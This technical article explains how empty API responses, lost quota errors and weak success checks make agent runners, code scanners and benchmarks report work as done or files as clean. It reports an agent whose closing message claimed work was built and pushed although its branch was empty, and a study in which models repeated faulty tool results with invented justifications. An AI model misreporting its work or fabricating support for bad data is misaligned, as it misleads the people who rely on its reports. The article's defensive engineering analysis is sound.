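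A transient fault lies in the provider's system and may disappear between one call and the next. *[Bug] gemini-3.7-flash* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, measured this with 30-minute audio transcriptions. Over three days in August, 8 of 17 identical calls to Gemini 3.7 Flash returned status 200 and no output. An older model, given the same recording and prompt in the same sessions, succeeded on all nine calls. In one session, the same request succeeded at 17:01:19, failed at 17:01:50 and 17:02:40, and succeeded again at 17:03:14. One of the eight empty responses had the stop reason `STOP`, as a normal answer would. The others had no candidates (Google's term for answers) or a malformed response.

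If each attempt failed independently at that rate, three attempts would all fail about one time in ten. A few retries are therefore worthwhile, but there should be a firm limit. Google billed about 45,000 input tokens for each empty response. In *Quota is decreasing even if model keeps return nothing*, a user's program was set to try up to 50 times, three seconds apart. Attempts 18 to 23 in the log returned nothing, and attempt 24 returned a genuine 429 error for an exceeded quota. A Google employee attributed the empty responses to safety filters, but no test confirmed this. Someone who read only the end of the log would blame the quota, but the empty responses came first, and the retries had probably helped exhaust the quota.

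### Telling the causes apart

The table compares these causes with a quota refusal, both as the provider sends it and after faulty transport code has suppressed it. Its entries are valid if no gateway has altered the fields. "Terminal event" applies only to streamed responses.

| Cause | HTTP status | Stop reason | Token counts | Terminal event | Error field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty end of turn | 200 | `end_turn` or `STOP` | Input counted; output 0 to 3 | Present | None |
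| Output spent on reasoning | 200 | `max_tokens`, `length`, or status `incomplete` | Output at or near the limit, nearly all of it reasoning | Present; `response.incomplete` at OpenAI | None |
| Safety refusal before any output | 200 | `refusal` or `content_filter` | Input counted; output 0 | Present | None; Anthropic adds `stop_details` |
| Fault in the model or hosted service | 200 | Varies; may be `STOP` or missing | Varies; may be missing | Often present | Usually none |
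| Quota refusal as sent | Usually 429, 402, 403 or 400 | None | None | None, because no stream began | Type and message |
| Quota refusal after the transport has swallowed it | Lost | Missing, or a default value | Missing, or zero for both input and output | None | Lost |

The input token count is often the most useful field for identifying why a response is empty. The usage record normally includes this count when a model or classifier handles a request. Anthropic's example of a refusal has 412 input tokens and no output. A request rejected for exceeding a quota has no such record, because the model never runs. An empty response with a positive input count therefore suggests a cause other than the quota. If the count is missing, the call may have been rejected, but this isn't proof because some services never report usage.

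This works only if the transport passes the fields on, which the faulty code in the first section did not do.

#### Output tokens but no text

If a response has no text but its usage record shows 1,500 output tokens, a model ran, so the provider can't have refused the call for lack of quota. If the stop reason is `length`, the model probably used all its allowed output tokens on reasoning.

An empty response can also have the stop reason `STOP`. *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content* describes this happening with about 1,500 tokens used, all apparently for reasoning. In the thread *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text*, developer Miguel Mendez found it in 5 of 500 requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The output limit was 65,536 tokens and the failed responses used at most 6,401 for reasoning, so raising the limit would not have helped. The table lists these cases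 as a fault in the model or service, for which a limited number of retries is sensible.

Mendez's failed responses also contained text. He had asked the API to include the model's reasoning, which in one case ended with "The final JSON is ready", although no JSON followed. Code that doesn't separate the reasoning from the answer would pass that sentence on as the result.

In another report, *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, the usage record shows 1,737 reasoning tokens and another 2,945 output tokens, but the response has no answer text. Reasoning can't account for those 2,945 tokens. Either the service dropped the text or its count was wrong, and the fields available to the customer don't show which.

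The count must be for the individual call, because usage accumulates over a whole run, as Cursor's staff noted. If a provider accepts three calls and refuses the fourth, the run's total is well above zero even though the last call never reached a model. A program that applies the table to that total would wrongly rule out an exhausted quota as the cause.

#### A gateway that removes the stop reason

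Gateways often translate each provider's stop reasons into a common set, which loses some detail. LiteLLM's *Output* gives the example of Gemini's `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`, which means the model tried to call a tool but got the format wrong. LiteLLM reports it as `stop`. An agent loop then finds no tool call and a normal stop reason, so it may stop mid-task. LiteLLM keeps the original value in a field called `native_finish_reason`, as does OpenRouter (*Standardized finish reasons*, 2025). A program should read that field before it consults the table.

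The original stop reason may be lost. kevin-hs-sohn, in *fix(models): surface empty LiteLlm streaming completions as error event*, lists model-not-found errors among the failures that reach Google's ADK as `stop`. The proposed change, still open in June 2026, would make ADK report an error whenever a stream has a stop reason but no text or tool call. It deliberately excludes streams with no content and no stop reason, which a swallowed quota error can produce.

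If the stop reason is missing, the token counts can still help narrow down the cause. If they show input tokens but no output tokens, the cause may be a refusal, an empty end of turn or a fault in the service, but it is probably not a spent quota. OpenRouter uses a similar test for billing and doesn't charge for the model's tokens when a response has no output tokens and a blank finish reason. A blank finish reason alone is weaker evidence. In *Groq API Bug Report*, a user describes streams from Groq that delivered their text but left the finish reason empty.

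When the gateway also removes the token counts, the customer has only a status of 200 and an empty string, as in the Cognite case. That isn't enough to identify the cause from the table, or even to rule out an exhausted quota, because a gateway or hosted service that calls another provider can exhaust its own quota and discard the error before it replies. The program should record a failure of unknown cause and keep the request ID, so that whoever runs the service can look up the original response.

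## How a missing answer becomes a completed task

An unexplained empty response does little harm if the software records it as a failure. Whether it does depends on how the agent loop decides that the agent has finished and how the runner decides that a finished agent has done its task. In many programs, the loop ends when a response contains no tool call, and the runner counts the task as done if it sees no error. An empty response with its error stripped out meets both conditions, so the runner records the task as completed.

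### The stopping rule

Agent loops usually stop at the first response that contains no tool call, and Anthropic describes Claude Code's loop this way. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the software keeps running tools and calling the model as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, treats a response with the stop reason "end turn" as normal, successful termination, according to its *Agent Loop* documentation.

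The two versions of the rule usually agree, but they can give different results when a response is damaged. If a response hits its length limit halfway through a tool call, a loop that checks the content may try to run the unfinished call, while a loop that checks the stop reason returns the response as final. If the stop reason is `tool_use` but the response contains no tool call, a loop that checks only the content would stop as if the work were done. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in that case asks the model for the missing call up to twice, then ends the turn with an error.

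Behind the rule is a short argument:

1. A model with work left asks for a tool.
2. This response contains no request for a tool.
3. Therefore no work is left.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is easy to check. The first premise is about models, but the software applies it to anything formatted as a response. The full premise is "if a model answered and work is left, the response contains a tool call". A missing tool call therefore proves only that no work is left or that no model answered. The stopping rule doesn't account for the second possibility, which is what happens when the quota runs out and the transport returns an empty answer.

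Ignoring it is reasonable if every failed call raises an exception, because then any response that reaches the loop came from a model. A developer who reviewed the loop without the transport would therefore find nothing wrong.

The first premise can also fail when a model did answer. A model that uses its whole output limit on reasoning makes no tool call, even though it has work left. The same can happen with tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. The server runs these tools in its own loop, with a default limit of ten iterations per request. When it reaches the limit, it returns a response with the stop reason `pause_turn` and no tool call for the customer's software to run. The work isn't complete, and the software should send the response back so that the model can continue.

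A model may also stop to ask the user a question, which is sensible in a chat but useless in an overnight run. If the software denies the model permission to use a tool, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. That report contains no tool call, so the loop ends just as it would after "Fixed the auth bug".

The agent's loop needs a stopping condition. A missing tool call is good evidence that a working model has stopped acting, but much weaker evidence that the task is complete.

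### Anthropic's sample loop

Anthropic publishes a sample function for tool use in its guide to stop reasons. Simplified, it looks like this:

```python
while True:
    response = call_model(messages)
    if response.stop_reason == "tool_use":
        messages += [response, run_tools(response)]
    else:
        return response        # everything else counts as final
```

Anthropic lists seven stop reasons, and six of them lead to the `else` branch, which a comment in the original labels as the final response. `end_turn` means that the model finished naturally, and `stop_sequence` means that it produced a string the developer had chosen as a stopping point. `max_tokens` and `model_context_window_exceeded` mean that the model was cut off, `pause_turn` that it was paused, and `refusal` that it declined the request.

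The sample is only a short demonstration. It returns the whole response, so the caller can still read the stop reason, which Anthropic tells developers to check every time. If a developer copies the loop but passes on only the text, the caller loses the stop reason. The sample also doesn't hide a refused call, because the SDK raises an exception for an error status and the loop doesn't catch it.

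Another sample in the same guide would be riskier to copy into an agent. To show how errors differ from stop reasons, it catches the SDK's general exception for error statuses and prints one message for a 429 and another for a 500. Python's `match` statement does nothing when no branch fits, and the sample has no branch for other statuses, so it would catch a 402 for a billing problem and print nothing. The same would happen with the 400 that Anthropic usually sends when customers reach their own spend limit.

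Even after a 429 error, the code prints its message and carries on. If the code were inside a function meant to return the model's response, that function would return `None`, Python's empty value. A loop that tried to read the stop reason from `None` would crash, and somebody would notice, but a loop written to tolerate missing values would stop without an error and pass on an empty answer.

### When the label and the error flag disagree

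Claude Code's result object has a `subtype` field and a true-or-false `is_error` field. Anthropic's overview of the agent loop presents `subtype` as the main way to check how a run ended, and its sample code prints "Done:" and the result text whenever `subtype` is `success`.

That check isn't enough. Anthropic explains in its Python SDK reference that when a run's final request fails, the label is `success`, not `error_during_execution`, and only the error flag is true. The `result` field, which normally holds the model's closing message, then contains the API's error message or nothing. If the quota runs out, the sample could therefore print "Done:" followed by a usage-limit message.

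In a one-off run, the SDK raises an exception after delivering the result, so the sample would then print that the session ended with an error. But a session that accepts further prompts normally stays open after an error result, so a program that checks only the label might never detect the failure.

The table shows how the fields combine in several situations.

| What happened | `subtype` | `is_error` | Where the cause appears |
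|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished its turn | `success` | false | `terminal_reason` is `completed` |
| The final API request failed | `success` | true | `terminal_reason`, for example `api_error` |
| The model declined the request | Usually `success` | true | `stop_reason` is `refusal` |
| A postponed tool was unavailable when the session resumed | `success` | true | `stop_reason` is `tool_deferred_unavailable` |
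| The run reached its turn limit | `error_max_turns` | true | The label and `terminal_reason` |
| A user's script blocked the prompt | `success` | false | Only the result text |

Claude Code records the HTTP status of a failed final request in `api_error_status`, but only when the result is labeled `success`. A program that looks for API errors only in results with an error label will therefore never find one. Anthropic recommends checking the stop reason first, then `terminal_reason`, and the label last.

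The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's reference for the TypeScript SDK. Users can attach scripts called hooks to Claude Code, and one kind runs when a user submits a prompt. If that hook blocks a prompt that would have started a turn, the result has the label `success`, an error flag set to false and a turn count of zero. The label and flag are the same as after a successful task, even though no model has worked on the prompt.

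A turn count of zero isn't a reliable sign of failure either. When several background tasks finish close together, Claude Code may answer all their notifications in one turn but still produce a result for each. All but the last of these results are empty and have zero turns, although nothing has gone wrong.

A program can also ask for output in a fixed format, such as a list of bugs with file names and line numbers. Anthropic warns that a result labelled `success` may contain no such output, and tells developers to treat that as a failure. This can happen when no output could satisfy the format, for example because a text field's minimum length exceeds its maximum.

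Sample code from Qoder, another maker of coding agents, already combines the checks by accepting a result only if the label is `success` and the error flag is not set. It also records whether any result arrived, which matters because the loop that reads the agent's messages in Anthropic's Python SDK can end normally after a fault. If the code that supplies the prompts raises an exception, the SDK logs it but doesn't pass it to the code reading the messages. A Python runner that records success when the loop ends could therefore count the task as completed despite this fault. In TypeScript, the same fault raises an exception in the code reading the messages.

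### Exit codes in unattended runs

Many runners check the exit code but not the result object. In a one-off run, Claude Code exits with a nonzero code after any error result, even one labeled `success`. Anthropic's Python SDK then raises a `ResultError` exception containing the result's fields. If the process exits with a nonzero code without reporting an error result, the SDK raises the more general `ProcessError`. The TypeScript SDK has no special class for either case, so the program receives an ordinary error with a message.

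LangWatch, which makes a testing framework for agents, advises developers to trust the error flag over the exit code. It checked the fields against Claude Code 2.1.205. In its example, trying to resume a session that no longer exists can set the flag. But if Claude Code crashes before it writes a result, there is no flag, and the exit code may be the only sign of the failure. It is safer to count the run as failed if either one indicates an error.

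An exit code alone can't show that a quota ran out. Gemini CLI, for example, uses code 1 for both API failures and general errors. Claude Code gives the cause in its result object, and Codex reports failed turns in its event format. A runner that saves only the exit code may therefore detect that a run failed, but not whether the user needs to wait for the quota to reset, add credit or fix the prompt.

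The number is also easy to lose. Suppose a script saves the agent's output with this command:

```bash
claude -p "Fix the failing tests" | tee agent.log
```

By default, the shell reports the exit code of the last command in the line, which is `tee`. If Claude Code fails and `tee` writes the log successfully, the script receives zero. The Bash setting `pipefail` prevents this.

### Archon and the message "SDK returned success"

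Archon, an open-source program that runs coding agents through multi-step workflows, mishandled these fields in April 2026. *fix(workflows): fail loudly on SDK isError results in DAG and loop nodes* (coleam00, 2026) describes the original fault. Archon marked an ordinary step as failed only if the agent had exceeded its budget. After any other error result, it stopped reading and kept whatever text had arrived, if any. It didn't check for error results at all in steps that repeat in a loop.

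A repeating step could therefore fail within seconds and produce empty text, and Archon would still start the next iteration. The error appeared only as a line in the log. coleam00 thought this probably explained an earlier report of iterations crashing after five seconds.

coleam00 merged a fix on 18 April. Archon now fails a step on any result with the error flag set, and it keeps the SDK's list of error messages, which it had previously thrown away. The fix deliberately adds no automatic retry. The label `error_during_execution` covers problems as different as an expired session, a crashed tool and a network interruption, and retrying all of them in the same way would hide the cause.

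Ten days later, *fix(workflows): surface Claude usage-limit failures* (kenaku, 2026) reported what Archon did when a Claude usage limit rejected a call. Claude Code sends a separate event when the state of a usage limit changes. The event's status is `allowed`, `allowed_warning` or `rejected`, and it can include the type of limit and the reset time. Archon ignored the `rejected` event, and the final result then arrived as an error labelled `success`.

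Because of the earlier fix, Archon failed the workflow, but it built the error message from the label, so the stated reason was "SDK returned success". The only error the old code checked for was an exceeded budget, so it would probably have treated the same result as a completed step. Stopping with a misleading message was better than reporting a false completion, but the message gave the user no reason to wait for the quota to reset. As kenaku points out, it also made the problem look like a contradiction inside Archon.

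kenaku proposed saving the latest `rejected` event and showing the type of limit, the reset time and the minutes remaining. An automated review warned that the new code might look for fields under the wrong names, such as `resetsAt` where the SDK sent `resets_at`, and then report the reset time as unknown. kenaku closed the proposal unmerged on the day it was opened.

### A subagent's error as its answer

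Another agent can also receive the false success. Before version 2.1.199 of Claude Code, if a subagent's API request failed permanently, the parent agent received the error text as the subagent's result. Anthropic's release notes list a reached usage limit as an example. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.199 Major Updates* (2026) covered the fix in early July.

Suppose the parent had asked a subagent to list every function that calls `login()`. Instead of the list, it would have received a sentence about a usage limit, returned as an ordinary answer. A capable model might well recognise that sentence as an error message, but software that checked only whether the subagent had returned text would have accepted it.

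If the whole account has run out of quota, the parent's next call fails too, so the parent can't act on the false result straight away. But a limit doesn't always cover both agents. Claude subscriptions have session and weekly limits that apply to all models, and separate limits for the Opus and Sonnet families, so a parent that uses Sonnet can keep working after its Opus subagent has reached the Opus limit.

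Version 2.1.199 reports a subagent's failed request to the parent as an error, with a message that the agent terminated early. If a rate limit, overload or server error interrupts a subagent that the parent is waiting for, and the subagent has already written some text, the parent receives that text with a notice that it is incomplete. Before this version, a subagent cut off in this way failed silently and its partial work never reached the parent.

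The second change introduced a new fault. A subagent searching a codebase can make many tool calls before it writes any text. If a rate limit interrupted it during those calls, version 2.1.199 had no text to save and returned an empty partial result instead of the error. In the `login()` example, the subagent might have found six of the functions in its first three searches, but the parent would have received none of them and no explanation. This was arguably worse than the original fault, because the old error text at least included the cause. A parent can mistake an empty result for a finding that no such functions exist. Anthropic has since fixed this, and a subagent interrupted after making only tool calls now returns the explicit error.

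A subagent could also stop early if its connection broke partway through a text response. Its last message would then be only a notice that the response might be incomplete. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code first prompts the subagent to continue, as it does in unattended sessions.

### Two runs that did no work

In two other cases, the agent ended normally and the runner reported success, but the branch contained no new commits. Neither developer found any sign of an exhausted quota, and better handling of API errors would not have helped.

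Push to Prod's *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* describes a task in GZA, a program that gives each coding agent its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. GZA instructed agents not to commit code until the tests passed. One agent completed most of its to-do list but reached its turn limit before writing any tests, so it had committed nothing. GZA deleted each task's worktree when the task ended, whether it had succeeded or failed, so the uncommitted code was lost.

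When the developer resumed the task, the agent received the surviving to-do list, with nearly every item ticked, and a fresh worktree with none of the code. It postponed one step, ticked the last one and finished after seven turns. GZA reported success, and the developer learned only from a later code review that the branch was empty. The model had answered every call, but its information about the remaining work was false, so the first premise of the stopping rule did not hold.

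*My AI Agent Spent $5.84 and Did Nothing*, by Beni, describes the other run. Beni's runner, MissionControl, had already completed a task to build a dashboard for mountain cameras for $2.48. It then started a retry with the same description on a different branch. After 14 minutes and 51 seconds, Beni received a notification that the retry was complete and had cost $5.84. The new branch had no commits.

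Claude Code had exited with code zero and the error flag was false, so the run passed the runner's only test for success, `code === 0 && !parsed.is_error`. In its closing message, the agent said the dashboard was built, verified and pushed. That was true of the first task, whose conversation Claude Code had restored, but the second task's branch was still empty.

Beni concludes that the agent read the old conversation, made one model call and declared the work done. The usage figures don't fit that account well. They show about 7.66 million tokens read from the cache, far more than a single call can hold even with a one-million-token context window. They also show 49,373 output tokens, while the closing message is a few sentences long.

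According to Anthropic's TypeScript reference, Claude Code's totals for a resumed session include the session's earlier calls, which may be part of the explanation. If this was already true when Beni ran the task, the $5.84 may include the $2.48 from the first run. That would still leave $3.36 and almost 15 minutes unexplained, so the agent probably did more than write one short answer. But it added no commits to the branch that the runner marked as complete.

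The runner's rule is therefore a separate fault from the loss of an API error. In Beni's case, the exit code and the error flag correctly showed that the process had ended without an error, but the runner treated this as proof that the work existed. Both values would have been the same even in a system that never lost an API error. Beni later added a check for new commits, which would have caught this run and would also catch a coding task that produced nothing because its first call was refused.

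One step in the original sequence did depend on whether any work had been done. The runner tried to open a pull request, and GitHub rejected it because the branch contained nothing new. By then the runner had already marked the task as completed.

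## When an empty result is read as "nothing found"

A coding task that changes nothing is suspicious, because the user asked for a change. An empty result from a search, code review or security scan doesn't raise the same suspicion. If a user asks an agent to look for security holes in a pull request, "none" is a valid answer, and usually the one the user hopes for. The repository is unchanged whether the agent read every file and found nothing or its provider refused the first call.

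### Two states in one field

A negative result means that the software examined an item and found nothing. A missing result means that it never examined the item, or didn't finish. Many programs store both in the same field, typically a list of findings:

```python
findings = reply.get("findings", [])
record(file, findings=findings, status="analysed")
```

If the model reviewed the file and found no problems, `reply` contains an empty list. If the provider refused the call, `reply` is itself empty, and `get` supplies an empty list as the default. An empty list therefore doesn't show whether the file was examined. The `status` field doesn't help, because the program sets it to the same value in every case.

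Some programs use a null value for "not examined" and an empty list for "nothing found". That distinction is lost if code uses `len(findings or [])`, which returns zero for both. A separate status is more reliable, provided the program sets it only when there is evidence that a review took place.

Readers can easily underestimate the damage because most of the report is still correct, and the correct findings give them no reason to doubt the rest. Suppose a scanner has 1,000 files to review, 30% of them contain a problem, and the quota runs out after 900. The report shows problems in 270 files and none in 730. Of those 730 files, 630 are clean. The scanner never reviewed the other 100, about 30 of which contain a problem.

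A result can also be missing because the software never selected the file for review. In *How to scan your code for security issues with DeepSec*, Copes points out that a scanner may report zero findings because the code is safe or because it looked at the wrong files. Vercel's deepsec, the scanner he describes, lists a project's entry points, such as web routes and scheduled jobs, and compares them with the files its search patterns reach. If important entry points are missed, setup stops before the paid part of the scan. This check only covers which files go to the model, so it can't detect a call that fails later.

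### How deepsec marked unread files as analysed

deepsec is open source and works in stages, which Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* describes. A fast pattern search, with no model involved, picks out security-sensitive files. Coding agents then investigate each one, tracing how data moves through the program and checking for existing protections. A second agent run rechecks the findings to remove false alarms.

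Scanning a large codebase with Vercel's *deepsec* can cost thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars, according to its README. Users could also run the scanner on an ordinary Claude or Codex subscription, but the README for version 2.0.8, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *deepsec* page, cautioned that subscriptions generally don't have enough quota for a full scan. It was therefore predictable that scans would run out of quota partway.

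deepsec gives files to an agent in batches. When quota errors left a batch with empty output, deepsec could parse that output as "no findings" and mark the files as `analyzed`, which made the run look complete (TKlerx, 2026, *fix(process): mark quota-limited batches partial and retryable*).

The mark also affected later runs. deepsec saves its progress so that a user can repeat an interrupted command and pay only for the remaining files. It skips files already marked as analysed. If a user had waited for the quota to reset and run the command again, deepsec would therefore have skipped the files that the quota error had affected.

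Deepsec detects edits to a file by checking its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so a false mark would last longest on files that nobody edits. Copes notes that deepsec was built largely for old code, such as authentication code written three years ago.

TKlerx proposed that deepsec mark all files in a batch as `error` if the batch reported errors and produced zero output tokens. Files marked `error` can be retried. The table shows the outcome for each combination of the two conditions.

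| Errors reported | Output tokens | Possible explanation | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | The provider refused every call | Yes |
| Yes | Some | A retry succeeded, or the quota ran out partway | No |
| No | None | The error was lost earlier, or the token count is missing | No |
| No | Some | Normal review | No |

The test is narrow, so it should rarely discard a good batch. Its weak point is the second row. If an agent reviews two of five files and its next call is refused, the batch has output tokens, so the test doesn't flag it and the three unread files could pass as analysed. The third row is also a problem, because the test relies on each agent's code to report errors. If that code suppresses a quota error, the first condition isn't met.

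The proposal also added a `partial` state for the whole run, which would apply whenever any files had failed. The command would then print "Processing partial." with the number of files to retry. Each file's status determines whether the next run examines it, and users can tell from the run's status that they shouldn't trust the report yet.

The proposal was still open at the end of May 2026. TKlerx had asked on 8 May whether another change, number 66, made it obsolete, and nobody had replied. By 10 May, the README for version 2.0.8 described a different remedy. If the account used for a run is out of quota or credit, deepsec stops, tells the user where to add more, and resumes where it left off when the user reruns the command. Vercel still documented this behaviour in August. *Deepsec*, a set of instructions for agents that operate the scanner, lists separate stop messages for exhausted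 gateway credit and an exhausted Claude subscription.

Unlike marking each batch as failed, stopping the scan avoids sending more batches that can't succeed. But deepsec has to recognise the quota error first, and the wording and codes of those errors vary. TKlerx's test works without knowing the cause, so it would still be useful as a second check when deepsec doesn't recognise the error.

A later template for running deepsec on a schedule separates the outcomes more thoroughly. *Run recurring security reviews with deepsec on Vercel* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists three results for a completed analysis: `clean`, `findings` and `no-changes`, the last for a repository with nothing new to review. Two others, `failed` and `timed-out`, cover runs that never reached a valid result. The analysis program can't report these two itself. The workflow that started it assigns them, so a run still gets the right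 label if the program stops without writing anything.

The template reviews only the files that have changed since the last successful analysis, so it stores a marker for that commit and moves it forward only when an analysis completes. If a failed run moved the marker, the next run would skip the unreviewed changes, much as deepsec skipped files with a false `analyzed` mark. A second marker records whether the results reached GitHub and Slack, so the template can resend a report without rerunning the analysis. It also sends a Slack message for every outcome, including clean ones, so that nobody mistakes a broken notification for a week with no findings.

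### The pipeline that scored everything zero

The same confusion can arise even when every model call succeeds. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes an incident with Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday, its daily scan scored about two dozen items for a user and rated none relevant. The user received an empty list, the log contained no error, and the cost looked normal.

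The model had reached its output limit in the middle of a string. The incomplete response was not valid JSON, the structured text format that the program expected, so the parser tried to repair it. The repair function collected every pair of key and value that it could find, whatever its level in the structure, and put them all in one flat object. A simplified example shows the effect:

```text
Received:  {"item_1": {"score": 8, "reason": "close match"},
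            "item_2": {"score": 3, "reason": "differ

Repaired:  {"score": 3, "reason": "differ"}
```

The next function looked for `item_1` and `item_2`, found neither, and gave each a score of zero. In this example, the model had rated the first item 8 out of 10, and that rating had arrived intact before the response broke off. The repair discarded it and returned an object that passed every type check.

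Two days later a second part of the program failed in the same way, with a different output limit, and a third part failed the day after that. According to the developer, the whole silent outage lasted four days.

TKlerx's test would not have caught this, since the model produced plenty of tokens and no component reported an error. Checking the stop reason would have revealed the truncation before parsing began. The developer recommends two other defences, both easy to implement. First, a parser that receives a truncated object should return either nothing or only the complete outer entries, and should never move inner fields up a level. Ordinary unit tests can check this without calling a model. Second, the code that reads the scores should check that the keys match the item identifiers in the request, and log a warning if they don't.

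These defences are not enough if missing scores still default to zero. With a correct parser, the example above would yield a valid score for `item_1` and nothing for `item_2`. A check for unexpected keys would pass because every key in the result is valid, and `item_2` would still get a zero. The program also has to compare the number of scores with the number of items and leave missing scores blank, so that a zero means only that the model judged an item irrelevant.

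### Lost samples in evaluations

Evaluations of language models, which score a model's answers to hundreds of tasks, have the same weakness. Scorers often mark an empty answer wrong, so in a test of coding skill, API failures make the model look less able than it is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same error makes the model look safer than it is. API failures can also make a model look safer in a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, because a scorer that searches for harmful content finds none in an empty answer and may count it as a refusal.

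SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real issues from open-source projects. The agent submits a patch for each issue, and the benchmark's software runs the project's tests on it unless the patch is empty. Besides solved and unsolved tasks, the software separately lists tasks with no submission, tasks with an empty patch, and tasks where the evaluation hit an error. But the headline score is normally the number of solved tasks divided by all tasks, so a task in any of these last three categories counts as a failure.

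The "empty patch" category doesn't record why the patch is empty. The model may have given up, or the provider may have refused the call. If a runner submits an empty patch after a refused call, it moves the task from the accurate category, "no submission", to one that suggests the agent tried. The error category doesn't cover this case, because it is for problems in testing the patch, such as a patch that can't be applied.

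Suppose an agent solves 300 of 500 tasks, and a spent quota prevents it from attempting 50 of the others. Counting those 50 as failures gives a score of 60%. Leaving them out gives 300 out of 450, or about 67%. With enough quota, the agent could have scored anywhere from 60%, if it solved none of the 50, to 70%, if it solved them all. With a range that wide, a three-point lead over another model would be weak evidence that the agent is better.

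Leaving out the lost tasks is fair only if they resemble the rest. They may not, because long tasks use more tokens and are more likely to run into a limit. The order in which tasks are run can also affect which ones are lost. SWE-bench task names begin with the project name, so an agent that works through them alphabetically and runs out of quota near the end loses tasks from the mathematics library SymPy but none from the web framework Django.

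Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is stricter about errors that reach it. By default, an error in one sample (its term for a single test item) makes the whole evaluation fail. If the user chooses to tolerate a certain number or proportion of errors, Inspect records each error with its sample and leaves that sample unscored. The log includes both the total number of samples and the number completed, so a reader can see how many are missing.

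This protection works only if the error reaches Inspect. If an agent wrapped inside Inspect catches a quota refusal and returns an empty string, the sample completes normally and a scorer looking for the right answer marks it incorrect. Inspect has a separate score value for "no answer", but its standard conversion to numbers turns that value into zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the difference shows only in the individual record and not in the average.

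### Failing closed

When a program can't determine whether a check passed, it fails open if it carries on as though the check had passed, and fails closed if it treats the unknown result as a failure. In the original fault, deepsec failed open by giving unread files the same mark as safe ones.

Anthropic documents two components that fail closed. The first is a gateway through which a company can route its employees' use of Claude Code. The company can set spending caps, and the gateway checks each request against its records of past spending. If it can't read those records, it blocks the request, even if the employee is well under the cap. The employee then sees the error "spend limit unavailable", whereas one who has reached the cap sees "spend limit reached". The distinction matters because a failure to read the records, unlike a spent cap, usually clears by itself soon.

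The second is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Claude Code also calls the classifier through an API, so the classifier can be rate limited, overloaded or slow to respond. When the review happens on the server and no verdict comes back, auto mode denies the action. The denial includes the reason, such as a timeout, when Claude Code can determine it, and indicates whether one retry could help.

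Failing closed can cause the opposite confusion, where an action that was never examined looks like one that was examined and rejected. In Claude Code before version 2.1.225, this happened when a separate safety filter blocked the request to the classifier because of something earlier in the conversation. The agent received the same rejection message as if the classifier had judged the action unsafe, and the denial counted towards the limit at which auto mode pauses. Claude Code now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe and to continue with other tasks. A system that fails closed therefore needs separate labels for a missing result and a negative one, just as a scanner does.

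Failing closed blocks work, and a small fault can block a lot of it. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token caused every classifier request to fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until the token was refreshed. On Amazon Bedrock, a customer whose account lacks access to the classifier model gets the same denial on each attempt until an administrator grants access. Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks during an outage and returning to the blocked action later, which is practical when a person is present but may leave an overnight job with nothing useful to do.

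Whether failing closed is worth the disruption depends on how much harm a wrong pass could do. The decision is easy for a scanner, since failing closed means reviewing some files again and failing open can leave a security hole undetected. The decision is closer for a spending cap. During a short outage of the spending records, failing open might allow only a few dollars of excess spending, while failing closed might halt a whole department. A long outage could allow far more excess spending. A permission check guards against actions that may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a database, so even a long delay can do less harm than a wrong pass.

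Anthropic limits the delay by stopping the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280 there was no limit, and an agent could keep proposing actions that auto mode could not approve. In an unattended run, reaching the limit ends the run with an execution error, which a runner can record as a failure.

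## What models do with empty or faulty tool results

In the cases so far, ordinary code treated an empty answer as a finished task or a clean scan. A model can make the same mistake. An agent may have plenty of quota and a model that is working normally, but a search service or database it uses may fail and return something that looks like a valid result. The model then has little besides the content of that result to judge from. Researchers test how models react by breaking tools on purpose, a method called fault injection, and comparing the agents' reports with known answers.

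### A calculator with wrong answers

In an early experiment of this kind, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models wrong calculator results with no error message. The test used 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations. For (2 + 3) × 5, for example, the calculator might return 21, 205 or -25 instead of 25. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5.

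The models often copied the calculator's wrong number and invented a justification for it. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the same model's best result without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped considerably, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

A warning doesn't necessarily make a model better at spotting errors, though. Sun and colleagues also mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and Command-R 62%, where guessing would give 50%. After a warning, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

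The same researchers tried a more natural setting, a simulated household robot with an action planner and an object detector. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 490 outputs from the planner and 214 from the detector. Their best F1 scores, which fall with both missed errors and false alarms, were 65 and 69 out of 100. The samples are small and the models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the models' tendency to trust a tool.

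The calculator is also a fairly easy test, because a model can do the sum itself and compare. An agent that queries a company's database for the number of overdue orders usually has no other way to work out the answer.

### Services that ignore part of a request

Commercial APIs can return misleading results even when nobody has broken them. In *SilentProbe*, for example, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a service that searches for people by job and employer. The requests differed only in how they described a person's seniority and the size of the company.

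| Call | Results | `employees_range` | `seniority` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,417 | `51,200` | `vp` |
| 2 | 0 | `51,200` | `vice_president` |
| 3 | 160,884 | `51-200` | `vp` |
| 4 | 160,884 | left out | `vp` |

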